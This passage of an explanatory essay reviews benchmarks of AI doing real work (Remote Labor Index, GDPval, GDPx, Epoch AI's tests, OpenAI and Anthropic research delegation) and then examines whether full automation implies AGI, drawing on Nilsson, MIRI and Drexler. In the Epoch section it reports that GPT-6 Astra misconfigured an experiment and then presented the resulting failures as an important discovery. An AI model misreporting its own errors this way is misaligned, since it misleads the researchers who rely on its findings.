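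In one project, the client supplied an old floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a new plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. In another project, Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring far better than earlier AI had, but the prongs holding the stone still looked careless. The evaluators would not have accepted either as finished work.

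Each model had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a critic agent that repeatedly sent work back for improvement. Some of the rise since the first scores could come from this better setup. The spending limit was $50 per project for most models but $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The 15.8% therefore measures a model together with its tools and budget, which is reasonable if the question is whether machines could do the work.

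Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge. The developers adjusted it until it accepted about 3% of earlier models' projects, as human evaluators had. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. To notice the fake bathroom picture, a judge had to open the 3D model in the right application and inspect it, which AI is weak at. An automated judge may therefore exaggerate progress most when models get better at producing work that looks finished.

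In these projects, the time a professional needs is a poor guide to how hard the work is for a model. Models succeeded at longer projects about as often as at shorter ones, and if anything slightly more often. They could finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music or testing a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Saying that AI can do "eight-hour tasks" may therefore be informative about software but misleading about other remote work. The AI Futures Project had faced a related problem in August, because nobody knew how long AI's time horizon would have to be before a company could do without human programmers.

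### Choosing and grading the tasks

GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, covers tasks from a range of occupations, and industry experts judge the results. OpenAI also tried an automated grader, which agreed with the experts about five percentage points less often than they agreed with each other. OpenAI does not regard the grader as a full substitute for them. This gap isn't directly comparable with the much larger overestimates on the Remote Labor Index, because it measures how often graders agree rather than the share of work they accept.

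People also disagree about which tasks such a benchmark should include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise benchmarks like GDPval for choosing fields by their share of economic output or from the O*NET inventory. They argue that AI's impact is uneven and that many tasks are not valuable enough to justify paying for the best models. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from 11 fields they consider especially valuable for advanced AI, including chip design, biology, finance and AI research, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate.

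This is a sensible way to compare the strongest models for demanding customers, but it makes GDPx less useful for judging full automation, which includes the work of government clerks and estate agents. Even if a model did every GDPx task perfectly, we would still need to know what share of people work in those 11 fields and what else their jobs involve. GDPval comes closer to a sample of the economy, though its tasks are still limited to those suited to a model working on a computer.

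### Work at Epoch AI

In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI tested whether AI could do their jobs by giving six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model received its own workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

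*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that work by the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, satisfied on average 65% of the items Epoch would use to assess a human employee's work. This does not mean the models could have done 65% of the work, because Epoch would have rejected every result or asked for revisions, and the missing items could be the hardest ones.

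In one pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens (units of text) for their answers, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra could have fixed the setting but instead reported the failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. The research would have failed even if it had satisfied most of the other items, because its main conclusion was wrong. An electrician's robot that does everything except diagnose faults has the same problem.

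The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while one of Epoch's designers made a simple one. The test banned help, whereas a new employee could have shown a draft to a colleague. This makes the test closer to "unaided" work than to ordinary employment, and a model that asked a few good questions might do considerably better.

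Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were then the leading models on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, so leading on benchmarks was not enough to do these jobs.

The tasks also changed as AI improved. Hong and colleagues removed a task for making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing it keeps the test challenging, but a test that drops tasks once AI can do them will understate how much work AI can do. If ten of a worker's 50 tasks became automatable and the testers removed all ten, the score on the remaining 40 could still be zero.

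### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers hand real work to AI agents every day. The company estimated that in October 2026 agents finished, without anyone intervening, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, as The Rundown AI reports. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also shows differences by kind of work, with estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

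These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and that choice changed over the year. To see how much this could matter, suppose agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. Researchers who delegated only serving code would see a success rate of 25%. If they later delegated 40 monitoring tasks for every 60 serving-code tasks, the rate would be

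0.4 × 79% + 0.6 × 25% ≈ 47%

even though the agents had not improved at all. Such a large change in the work is unlikely, and the agents surely did improve. The example only means that a doubling of the success rate need not reflect a doubling of ability.

The figures also don't include work that nobody would delegate yet. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue. This is consistent with agents failing at 65% of delegated four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, because a system meets the definition if it sometimes completes a task that would take a researcher a few days. An employer that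 wanted to replace its researchers would need to know how often the system fails.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, and Anthropic weights each task by how long it would take a person. Claude itself provided some of the ratings, which is a weakness if AI judges overrate work as much as the one that graded freelance projects. OpenAI's 46% is the share of delegated tasks that succeeded, so it could be higher than Anthropic's 26% even if Anthropic had automated more of its research.

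In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop", consistent with Epoch's findings. They said people came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviews covered, but that OpenAI's coding agent Codex helped produce important insights about training for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay better than AI at coming up with ideas. If these jobs still need people because of their judgement, that may not last long.

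### Physical work

None of these benchmarks includes work with a robot, and the two forecasts from 2026 exclude physical jobs. Even if the AI Futures Project's date for white-collar work is right, full automation could be decades away. The dates for HLMI and FAOL do cover physical work, but respondents had to guess how fast robots would improve. They thought robots would probably be able to fold laundry within ten years and install the wiring in a new home within 17 years.

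House wiring would make a good test of physical work. The survey question specifies what the machine is told and rules out further human input, and building inspectors could grade the result against the electrical code they apply to people's work. Testers would need much more than a video of a robot successfully wiring one room. They would need many different houses, because a robot that had practised in one could fail in another with thicker walls or an awkward attic. They would also have to count every time somebody freed a trapped cable, and include the robot's purchase and maintenance in the price.

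### From a sample to all human work

Fable 5's score of 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index does not mean that AI can do 15.8% of human work. In general, if work falls into categories and category k accounts for a share wₖ of all working hours, the share of work that machines can do is

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where sₖ is the share of hours in category k that machines can do. The index provides evidence about s for one category, remote freelance projects. Suppose, purely for illustration, that such projects were 10% of all work and that 15.8% was exactly right for them. They would contribute 1.6 percentage points to the total. If nobody had measured the other 90%, the total could be anything from 1.6% to 91.6%.

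Even the figure for freelance projects is uncertain. Fable 5 succeeded at 38 of the index's 240 projects, or 15.8%. If the 240 were a random sample of similar projects, the margin of error would be about five percentage points in either direction. They are probably not a random sample, because a benchmark needs projects with a clear brief, files that the organisers can share and a finished product that an evaluator can compare. These requirements exclude work such as a consultant spending three months working out what a client really wants.

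The measured success rate also depends on whether projects count equally or are weighted by hours or pay. At OpenAI, agents were less successful at longer tasks, so weighting tasks by length would lower the overall success rate. In the Remote Labor Index, length made little difference, so weighting by hours should not change the score much. Weighting by pay could change it if the projects that AI does well are also the cheapest.

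A project score is also a poor guide to how many freelancers would lose their jobs, because the projects that AI can do might be spread across all designers or make up all the work of a few. Freelancers also find clients, negotiate prices and deal with people who change their minds, none of which appears in the finished product. But AI that fails at a project may still do most of it and greatly reduce the time a person needs, so AI could have a large effect on employment even if the automation rate is low.

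Even a perfect score would not establish full automation. If a system succeeded at all 240 projects, statisticians could be 95% confident only that its failure rate on similar projects was below about 3/240, or one in 80. That could still leave some tasks that machines can't do, and the definitions of HLMI and FAOL require machines to be able to do everything. A sample can show that machines are far from that standard, as all the current samples do for the work they cover. To find the last tasks that machines can't do, researchers would have to search for them specifically, much as Grace and colleagues did when they asked people to name the last job to be automated.

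## The argument that full automation implies artificial general intelligence

Machines that could do all human work would be able to write novels, run hospitals and rewire old houses. Many people conclude that such machines would have to include an artificial general intelligence (AGI). There are at least four arguments for this, based on the definition of AGI, the work of planning and managing, an "employment test" that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005, and the way work keeps changing. All four are about whether machines could do all human work, not whether people would use them to do it.

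### True by definition

The shortest argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI is AI that can do every task people can do.
2. Under full automation, machines can do every task people can do.
3. So full automation is AGI.

Korinek and Suh's broadest definition of AGI makes the first premise true, and the second is true if "human work" includes unpaid tasks. Anyone who accepts both must accept the conclusion, but learns only that two phrases mean the same thing. Someone who agrees that full automation is AGI in this sense might then add that an AGI has goals of its own, and infer that full automation requires a machine with its own goals. That inference changes the meaning of AGI, since neither premise was about goals.

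The obvious way to resist the argument is to define AGI differently. In *What is AGI?* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, defined general intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals efficiently in many domains, which is often associated with applying what was learned in one domain to another. MIRI imagined a "Kludge AI" that combined the best specialised algorithms of the day and would be superhuman at a few tasks but terrible at most. MIRI did not count it as general because it might be unable to solve unfamiliar problems or transfer what it had learned.

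If engineers kept adding algorithms until the Kludge AI could do every existing task, it would be an AGI by Korinek and Suh's definition. But if it needed another algorithm for each new task, MIRI could reasonably argue that it still lacked general intelligence.

Others think that doing every task is too high a bar. AI Impacts points out that a machine at least as good as people at each skill would be far better than people at many of them, so the first "human-level" machine would seem superhuman. An alternative is to call a machine human-level if it can compete with a person overall, making up for missing skills with superhuman ones. AGI could then arrive long before full automation, since no person can do every job either. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) links the concept to a prediction that AI will approach and then exceed human generality. Machines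 that could do all human work would, as a group, far exceed human generality, but it wouldn't follow that any one of them did.

### One system or many

Two statements about machines are easy to confuse:

- For every task, there is a system that does it: ∀t ∃s D(s, t)
- There is a system that does every task: ∃s ∀t D(s, t)

Full automation, on most definitions, requires only that every task has some system that can do it. This would be true if one system could do every task, but it is a logical mistake to infer directly from full automation that one system could do everything. Every lock in an office building may have a key that opens it even if no key opens them all.

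The mistake is easy to fix, though. Suppose a machine can identify, for each task t, a system c(t) that is able to do it. That machine could receive a task, pass it to c(t) and return the result. Together with the other systems, it could do every task.

If every task has a system that can do it, then a correct assignment of tasks to systems exists mathematically, but there may be no machine that can work it out. People now do much of this work when they pick a program for a job or call the right firm. Receptionists, dispatchers and general contractors are paid to do it. Full automation has to cover their work too, so it already includes machines that can choose the right system for a task. Every request can go first to the machine that does the choosing, so no other system is needed to select that machine.

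How capable the chooser must be depends on the form requests take. If they come from a fixed list of 1,000 named tasks, a table with 1,000 rows is enough. But a homeowner is more likely to report that the kitchen lights flicker when it rains. The chooser has to infer that there may be a leak and send a roofer as well as an electrician, probably with instructions to make the wiring safe first. If every specialist were perfect but the chooser sent 5% of requests to the wrong one, the collection would fail on 5% of requests.

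Once the choosing is automated, the remaining disagreement is about whether the collection and its chooser count as one system. Alan Turing's idea of a universal machine suggests that counting as one system may require very little. Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, quotes Turing's remark that a single machine can do many different jobs, so the engineering problem of building a machine for each job is replaced by "the office work" of programming. By that standard, a computer with a thousand unrelated programs is one machine that does a thousand jobs, though people may have had to write all the programs.

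A stricter standard might require that the parts share what they learn, as MIRI's emphasis on transfer suggests, or that they form a single trained model. Even the single-model standard is ambiguous in some cases. Developers can take a foundation model, a large model trained once on broad data, and adapt separate copies of it to law, radiology and bookkeeping. The copies share their original training but may no longer learn from one another, so one could count them as one system or three.

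People could agree on every fact about a collection of AI services and still disagree about whether to call it an AGI, because they care about different things. A customer who wants to send every request to one address needs only a chooser that forwards each request to a suitable service. Someone who hopes that progress in physics will improve the same AI's work in medicine needs the services to share what they learn. Someone who fears a machine with its own long-term plans needs to know whether any part is an agent, and a chooser that only forwards requests hardly counts as one.

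### Planning, delegating and managing

Choosing a specialist is one small part of coordinating work. The argument from coordination is more ambitious:

1. Planning, delegating and managing are human work.
2. Under full automation, machines can therefore do them for every project.
3. A system able to manage every project would have to understand all kinds of work and pursue goals over time.
4. So full automation requires a general agent.

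Management is clearly work, since firms pay a great deal for it, and there may be more of it as automation spreads. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo observes that where AI has had a large effect, people have typically moved to new tasks such as setting goals, monitoring AI systems and integrating their decisions. Machines that left these tasks to people would not have achieved full automation.

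Most of what managers do would count as work even if setting goals were left to customers, as when a homeowner chooses a kitchen layout. A chief executive who decides which factory to close is doing paid work for the owners, and their goal of making money does not determine the choice.

Others doubt that machines can manage people at all. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *What Will Remain for People to Do*, Susskind cites a popular claim that machines struggle with tasks that need social intelligence. If that remained true of management, full automation would be impossible. But this would not refute the claim that full automation would require AGI if it were possible.

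The argument is weak where it infers that a system able to manage every project must understand everything. Managers usually cannot do the jobs of the people they manage. A hospital's director need not be able to remove an appendix, but does need some way to judge the surgeons, such as complication rates or the opinions of other surgeons. Management can also be split up. One department sets the budget, another hires, and a ward manager writes the rota.

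The distinction between "every" and "one" applies here too. Every project could have a machine that manages it, even if no single machine manages them all. Some coordination needs no overall manager. For example, bakers, millers and farmers supply a city with bread mainly by responding to prices and orders, without anyone in charge of the whole supply.

The argument is better support for the claim that some of the machines would be agents. In a two-year research programme with disappointing early results, somebody has to decide whether to continue, change the method or spend the money elsewhere, and then decide again after the next results. Software that handled this alone would be an agent. One might avoid that conclusion by having one system propose plans, another evaluate them, and the owner approve each stage. An owner who only picks from a few clear options is still much like the homeowner,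 but one who has to read for two days before deciding is doing a research manager's work.

Even then, an agent that runs one research programme need not be able to run a hospital. So the premises better support the conclusion that full automation would involve many limited agents than the conclusion that it would involve a general one. They would support the stronger conclusion if projects depended on each other so much that nobody could manage one well without understanding all the others. Large human organisations operate without anyone who understands all their projects, though often badly.

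### Nilsson's employment test

Nilsson, one of AI's early researchers, predicted in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984) that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil, and he thought people should welcome this. His 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* proposed measuring AI by the jobs it could do. This employment test would replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

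To pass Nilsson's test, programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs they could do acceptably would measure progress. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces his sample from an American list of more than 1,500 jobs. The sample includes dishwasher, roofer's helper, geographer, paralegal, and marriage and family counsellor. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. His reply was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", since people do all of those jobs.

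The argument behind the test is roughly this:

1. Human-level AI is the ability to do what people do.
2. Jobs are a fair sample of what people do.
3. So programs that could do all the jobs would amount to human-level AI.

Nilsson used "human-level AI" to mean much the same as others mean by AGI. MIRI recounts that he required only that machines be *able* to do the jobs, not that anyone had automated them, partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as making buggy whips did.

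Nilsson's best-known statement on the subject is the converse claim, from a 2005 article, that real human-level AI would "necessarily imply" that machines could do most paid tasks. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) quote it in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, as does Brynjolfsson (2022). In a later history of the field, Nilsson (2010) wrote that achieving human-level AI implies "(at least)" knowing how to build machines that can do what we now pay people to do. Both statements imply that AGI would make automation possible, but they leave open whether automation could come about without AGI.

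The test itself does depend on the inference from automation to AGI, but its scoring makes that inference doubtful. Fifteen hundred programs that each did one job would score as well as one program that did all of them. Nilsson was aware of this possibility. The 2005 article mentions special-purpose systems as one way to work towards automation, then recommends another. In the 2008 lecture, Nilsson listed skills such as game playing, theorem proving and speech recognition, and asked whether some combination of them would "add up" to human-level AI. Nilsson said we would have to wait and see which approach would succeed.

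MIRI, which favoured the employment test as a working definition of AGI, suggested making it more precise with a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence. No one person could pass them all, but MIRI thought that many unusually skilled people might pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each. It thought an AGI could train itself much faster. The test is therefore fair to a system that learns jobs as people do. But a collection of programs, each written by engineers for one exam, would also pass, and such a collection is close to the Kludge AI that MIRI refused to call general.

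Earlier researchers had already mistaken success at particular tasks for general intelligence. Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, although they added that there might be some trick to it. Deep Blue later beat the world champion but could do nothing else. MIRI also gives the example of driving, which an AI scientist in the 1960s might have expected to need general intelligence. Google made its early self-driving cars work partly by mapping almost every road in detail beforehand. If all 1,500 jobs have tricks of this kind, machines could pass the whole test with no more general intelligence than Deep Blue.

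### Why Nilsson wanted systems that could learn

In 2005, Nilsson instead recommended a general-purpose "educable" system. It would start with a minimal but still extensive set of built-in abilities, including the ability to learn, and people could then teach it any of thousands of jobs.

One reason is that builders cannot foresee everything a machine will have to do. In 1996 Nilsson challenged researchers to build an errand robot for an ordinary office building. It had to do any task its users might reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and arms, and to keep working for a year without being reprogrammed, though people in the building could instruct and train it. Nilsson did not think its makers could program it in advance for every request, so it would have to plan and learn.

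Another reason is that hard skills depend on easier ones. Nilsson agreed with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who had argued in 1961 that a learning system needs a graded series of problems, each solvable by combining methods it developed on earlier ones. Turing had similarly suggested in 1950 writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it. An engineer who builds separate systems for roofing, cleaning and repairs has to give each one the basics, such as recognising a ladder and not stepping off it. Having to repeat this work is also one reason to think general systems are cheaper.

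In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), Nilsson expected general programs to use specialised ones as tools, much as people do, and he called systems that could learn to use such tools "habile". A habile system is therefore a collection of specialised programs plus a chooser, with most of the intelligence in the chooser. The opposite design would have capable specialised programs and a chooser that did little more than look up names in a table. Both designs might pass the employment test, and the argument from jobs gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

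Adams and colleagues required that an AGI take on new tasks without being reprogrammed. They pointed to IBM's question-answering system Watson, which had just beaten two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy!. Engineers would have had to reprogram much of Watson to use its technology for insurance or call-centre support, which the researchers compared to performing brain surgery on a person before each new sort of task. They allowed an AGI's structure to change dramatically over time, provided that the agent made the changes itself.

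This was a demanding requirement in 2012. Today people routinely move a language model from quiz questions to insurance letters by giving it different instructions. But it is unclear what counts as "the agent itself" in a collection of systems. If one system writes new programs for the others, each of the others needs a programmer, but the collection as a whole does not.

### Tasks that do not exist yet

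The errand robot faced tasks that its builders had not thought of. Over a longer period, machines would also face tasks that nobody had thought of. That suggests a fourth argument:

1. People keep creating new kinds of work.
2. A fixed set of systems can do only the tasks for which its builders prepared it.
3. So machines can go on doing all the work only if something among them learns new tasks.
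4. Anything that can learn whatever new tasks come along is generally intelligent.
5. So lasting full automation requires AGI.

To see how quickly a fixed set could fall behind, suppose there are 1,000 tasks today and machines can do them all. If the list grows by 5% a year and no task drops out, there will be about 1,629 tasks after ten years. The original systems will cover

1,000 / (1,000 × 1.05¹⁰) ≈ 61%

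of them, and about 38% after twenty years. The 5% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. With growth of 1% a year, the systems would still cover about 91% after ten years.

In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), Restrepo and the economist Daron Acemoglu picture tasks as a line of fixed length, running from simple to complex. Machines take over tasks from the simple end, while inventors add more complex tasks at the other end, making the simplest ones obsolete. Automation makes labour cheaper relative to machines, so inventing new tasks for people becomes more profitable. If new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, people keep a steady share of the work.

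In a model like this, old tasks drop out, so a fixed set of systems loses coverage faster. If 50 new tasks replaced the 50 oldest each year, the original systems would cover 50% of the list after ten years and none after twenty.

Acemoglu and Restrepo assume, however, that people have an advantage over machines in the newer tasks. An older view of automation makes this plausible. As Susskind explains, Autor and others argued in 2003 that machines could do routine tasks, which rely on knowledge people can put into words, but not tasks that rely on tacit knowledge. Nobody has yet written a procedure for a task that has only just appeared, so people would do it first. The assumption is less secure now that AI learns many tasks from examples. Pacific Standard's *The Future of Work* argues that machines will also be able to do many of the newly created kinds of jobs.

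Even if new tasks aren't really new, and new jobs only recombine old pieces of work as they do in Korinek and Suh's model, machines would still have to learn each new combination. Sometimes they would probably have to learn more than that. For example, the first people to inspect wind turbines already knew how to climb, look for cracks and write reports, but they had to find out which cracks mattered.

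A more pedantic objection is that full automation need not last. The surveys ask when machines will be able to do every task, so a fixed set of systems could meet the definition on the day it was finished and fail it a month later. Few people would be satisfied with that. But any set of machines that needs time to learn will be slightly behind. If the list grows by 5% a year and machines can do each new task after a delay of d years, they cover a share of

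1 / 1.05ᵈ

of the tasks at any moment. A delay of one year gives about 95%, and a delay of one month gives about 99.6%. People need time to learn new tasks too, so it would be unreasonable to demand that machines have no delay at all. The important question is who does the updating.

At present, people do much of the work of automating new tasks. They notice that a new kind of work has appeared, collect examples, and build or adapt a system. Deep Blue did not need general intelligence because its engineers had it, and Google's cars likewise relied on the general intelligence of the people who decided that they needed detailed maps. Each success showed that a machine could do one impressive task without general intelligence, but not that machines could keep finding new methods without people. Full automation would have to include the engineers' work, so machines would have to supply whatever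 the engineers contributed.

Nilsson quotes a related argument from 1965 by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, and machine intelligence would then grow explosively. The new-task argument depends only on the more modest point that designing machines is part of the work to be automated.

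The argument therefore gives good reason to think that lasting full automation requires some part of the collection to learn. If AGI means a collection that can learn to do whatever people can do, then lasting full automation implies AGI, even by something like MIRI's demanding standard. This result is more substantial than the one from definition because it follows from how work changes, not just from a choice of words.

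It still does not follow that one member of the collection can learn everything. For every new task there might be a system that learns it or builds another system for it, even if no single system can handle all new tasks. If a fixed number of builders faces an endless supply of new tasks, at least one builder must handle endlessly many, but those tasks could all be alike. For example, a system that builds software for an unlimited number of new tax forms is still narrowly specialised. The number of builders also need not stay fixed if some of them can build new builders, which is Drexler's answer to the problem.

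The claim that full automation requires a single general learner needs a further premise, for example that unfamiliar tasks draw on so many fields at once that no combination of specialists could learn them. An electrician called to a new kind of battery plant may need to know chemistry, wiring and local regulations, and to notice what the operators leave out. Whether one learner must have all of these abilities, or several can share enough information to do the job together, depends on how well separate systems work together, which logic alone cannot settle.

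## How comprehensive AI services would cover every task

To keep up as work changes, machines must be able to learn new tasks, but no single system has to learn them all. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* describes how a collection of AI services might do this together. Some services would do the tasks that people ask for. Others would match each request to a suitable service, or build a new one when no existing service could do the job.

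Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published the report in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on the language model GPT-2. Drexler (2023) revisited the report in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years* and thought its abstract model still fitted AI quite well, although the technology had developed in ways he had not expected.

### What makes a system a service

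A service is a task that a system does for a client. The client can be a person who wants a letter translated, or it can be another piece of software. A travel-booking service might use a translation service to read hotel reviews, and the translation service might use another service that recognises text in photographs.

The definition covers what a system delivers and leaves open how it works inside. A company could build a travel-booking service from forty small programs or from one large model. Drexler takes this idea from software engineering, where programmers agree on what a component should do and can then rebuild it without changing the rest of the program.

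His main example is the ideal translator, which would use its very broad knowledge for one narrow purpose. Its job ends when it produces the translation, and it does not have to remember earlier texts or act on the events they describe. Developing a translator can also be a bounded job, which starts with sample translations and a computing budget and ends with a working translator.

In 2019, Drexler expected services to stay narrow because of the pressure to make them cheap and fast. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, and an efficient translation system would not waste resources on the ability to plan a car's route. This prediction has not held up well, because many people now get their translations from general language models that can also plan routes and write code. In the 2023 follow-up, Drexler says he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but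 a single general technology turned out to provide many different services.

The definition still applies to general models. If someone gives a general model a letter to translate, with no other tools and no memory of earlier work, the model is providing a bounded service even though it could do other tasks. But those bounds come from how people have set the model up, and a user can remove them by typing a different request. A system that had learned only to translate would be harder to misuse.

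The upper limit on a service's size is less clear. Drexler counts engineering design, scientific inquiry and long-term planning as services. A system that ran a two-year research programme on a fixed budget and delivered a final report would fit the definition, because its time, resources and results would be bounded, but it would also be an agent. The claim that services could do all human work is therefore much bolder if most services resemble translators than if many resemble research directors.

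### Automating AI research

New services come from research and development, which people mostly did in 2019. Drexler argues that machines could take this over as well:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks step by step.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will make it possible to automate all of AI research step by step.

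The conclusion follows, but Drexler assumes the first premise, so the argument gives no evidence that full automation will ever be feasible. It does show that anyone who expects machines to be able to do everything must include AI research, and can't count on human researchers to keep adding new services. It doesn't imply that tasks will be automated in any particular order, so it is compatible with the view of many survey respondents that computer and mathematical jobs will be among the last to be automated.

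The premises would also be true if one brilliant artificial scientist did all the research. Drexler has a separate reason for expecting many systems, which is that AI research already consists of loosely connected tasks. Some people invent training methods, while others design chips, write benchmarks or talk to users. None of them needs to be good at everything. Developing a single service involves roughly these steps:

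1. Find out what the client wants, and ask questions if the request is unclear.
2. Define the task and suggest ways to do it.
3. Build or train a system, with existing parts where possible.
4. Test it, for example by having other systems look for its faults.
5. Put it to use and monitor it.
6. Collect feedback, improve the system and test it again.

Each step could be a service, and developers could automate the testing while people still talked to clients. The examples in Drexler's report date from around 2017, when software could search for better network designs and training algorithms. People still had to specify what the software should search through, and Drexler expected that this work, like fundamental innovation, would require human insight for some time. By 2026, OpenAI's researchers were using agents that went well beyond such searches.

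Each improvement can then speed up later ones. Suppose a research service discovers how to train models with half as much computing. The service that builds translators can use the discovery, and so can the service that trains the next generation of research services. AI development gets faster even though no system has rewritten itself. Many earlier writers expected this feedback loop to take place inside a single self-improving machine. Drexler replies that putting the research process inside one machine would not make it any simpler, because the machine would still have to contain everything that automated research requires.

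The feedback loop could be fast well before people dropped out of it. If a project takes 1,000 hours of human work and machines take over 900 of them, the same people can finish ten times as many projects. If machines take over 990, those people can finish a hundred times as many. Drexler calls such progress *asymptotic*, meaning that the human share shrinks towards zero but might never reach it.

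He expects the remaining people to spend their time describing tasks and judging results. Project managers and software designers are now paid to do much of this work, so full automation would be feasible only if machines could do it too. The report's suggested services include AI consultants that discuss possible products with clients and models that predict which outcomes people would approve of, so in principle the services cover these jobs.

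However, Drexler thinks senior decision-makers will probably keep control of strategy, where speed matters less and they have time to evaluate advice from AI. A chief executive who chose among excellent AI-written plans would still be doing paid work. So in the world Drexler considers likely, machines might be able to do all human work without ever doing all of it.

### Separating learning from competence

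People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for already being able to do difficult things. Drexler thinks discussions of advanced AI confuse these two meanings because people learn and work with the same brain. But an expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve hard problems. Similarly, software developers often train a system and then release a fixed version, which does its job without learning from the work.

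According to the argument from new tasks, something in the collection of services must learn, and in Drexler's model the development services can do most of the learning. A robot that wires houses could keep the same skills all month while a development service collects reports from every such robot, trains a better version, tests it and sends it to all of them.

Drexler's example is self-driving cars. If N cars share what they record, they need only 1/N of the time to gather a given amount of experience, and each car bears 1/N of the cost of training. Suppose a dangerous situation comes up once in a million miles. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet it about once a century. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving the same distance, would meet it about 1,000 times a year, so the developers could prepare every car for a situation that most human drivers never see.

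Pooling is less useful when the important facts concern only one client. A counselling service could not use records of a million other people's sessions to find out what a particular client was hiding. But Drexler's model allows a system to adapt on the job while getting its general skills from central training, so the service could keep notes on each client and read them before every session. Notes might be a poor substitute for having known someone for ten years, but human counsellors also forget things, so it is hard to say how much would be lost.

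Drexler adds in his follow-up that language models have made the separation even clearer, because they learned a great deal from text without having to act in the world.

### A map of tasks and services

Human organisations can do things that no individual could, because their members specialise. A chemical company needs experts in organic chemistry, finance and customer relations, who can train at the same time because each subject depends little on the others. Drexler expects AI to divide labour for similar reasons, which would require a way to get each task to the right service.

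He pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of this space, like a tile on a floor. A service that reads one kind of tax form is a tiny tile, and a service that answers questions about any document is a large one. Gaps between tiles are tasks that no service can do yet. The floor could have a million small tiles or a few enormous ones, so the picture also fits foundation models that each cover many tasks.

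Software could use such a map by describing each task and each service with a list of numbers, called a *vector*. A common way to compare two vectors a and b is

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| |b|)

where |a| is the length of a, the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². If none of the numbers are negative, the result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The table shows an invented example with three numbers per vector, for how much a task involves images, engineering and language. The request is to find cracks in photographs of a bridge.

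| | Images | Engineering | Language | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request: find cracks in photographs of a bridge | 4 | 3 | 0 | – |
| Service that inspects roads from photographs | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Service that writes captions for holiday photographs | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0.64 |
| Service that translates engineering manuals | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0.36 |

The request would go to the road inspector. Real systems use vectors of tens to thousands of numbers, and nobody decides in advance what each number means. Training adjusts the vectors until similar things are close together. For Drexler's purpose, developers would train on records of how well each service had done at each task, so that a service's closeness to a task would predict good performance.

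The search is easy. One method Drexler cites finds 100 close matches among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds on a single processor, and Alibaba used it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. A shopper loses very little by getting the second-best pair of shoes, but two tasks with nearly identical descriptions can require different skills. The description of removing an ordinary wall, for example, is very similar to that of removing a load-bearing one. Drexler allows for checks besides similarity, and the matching would certainly need them.

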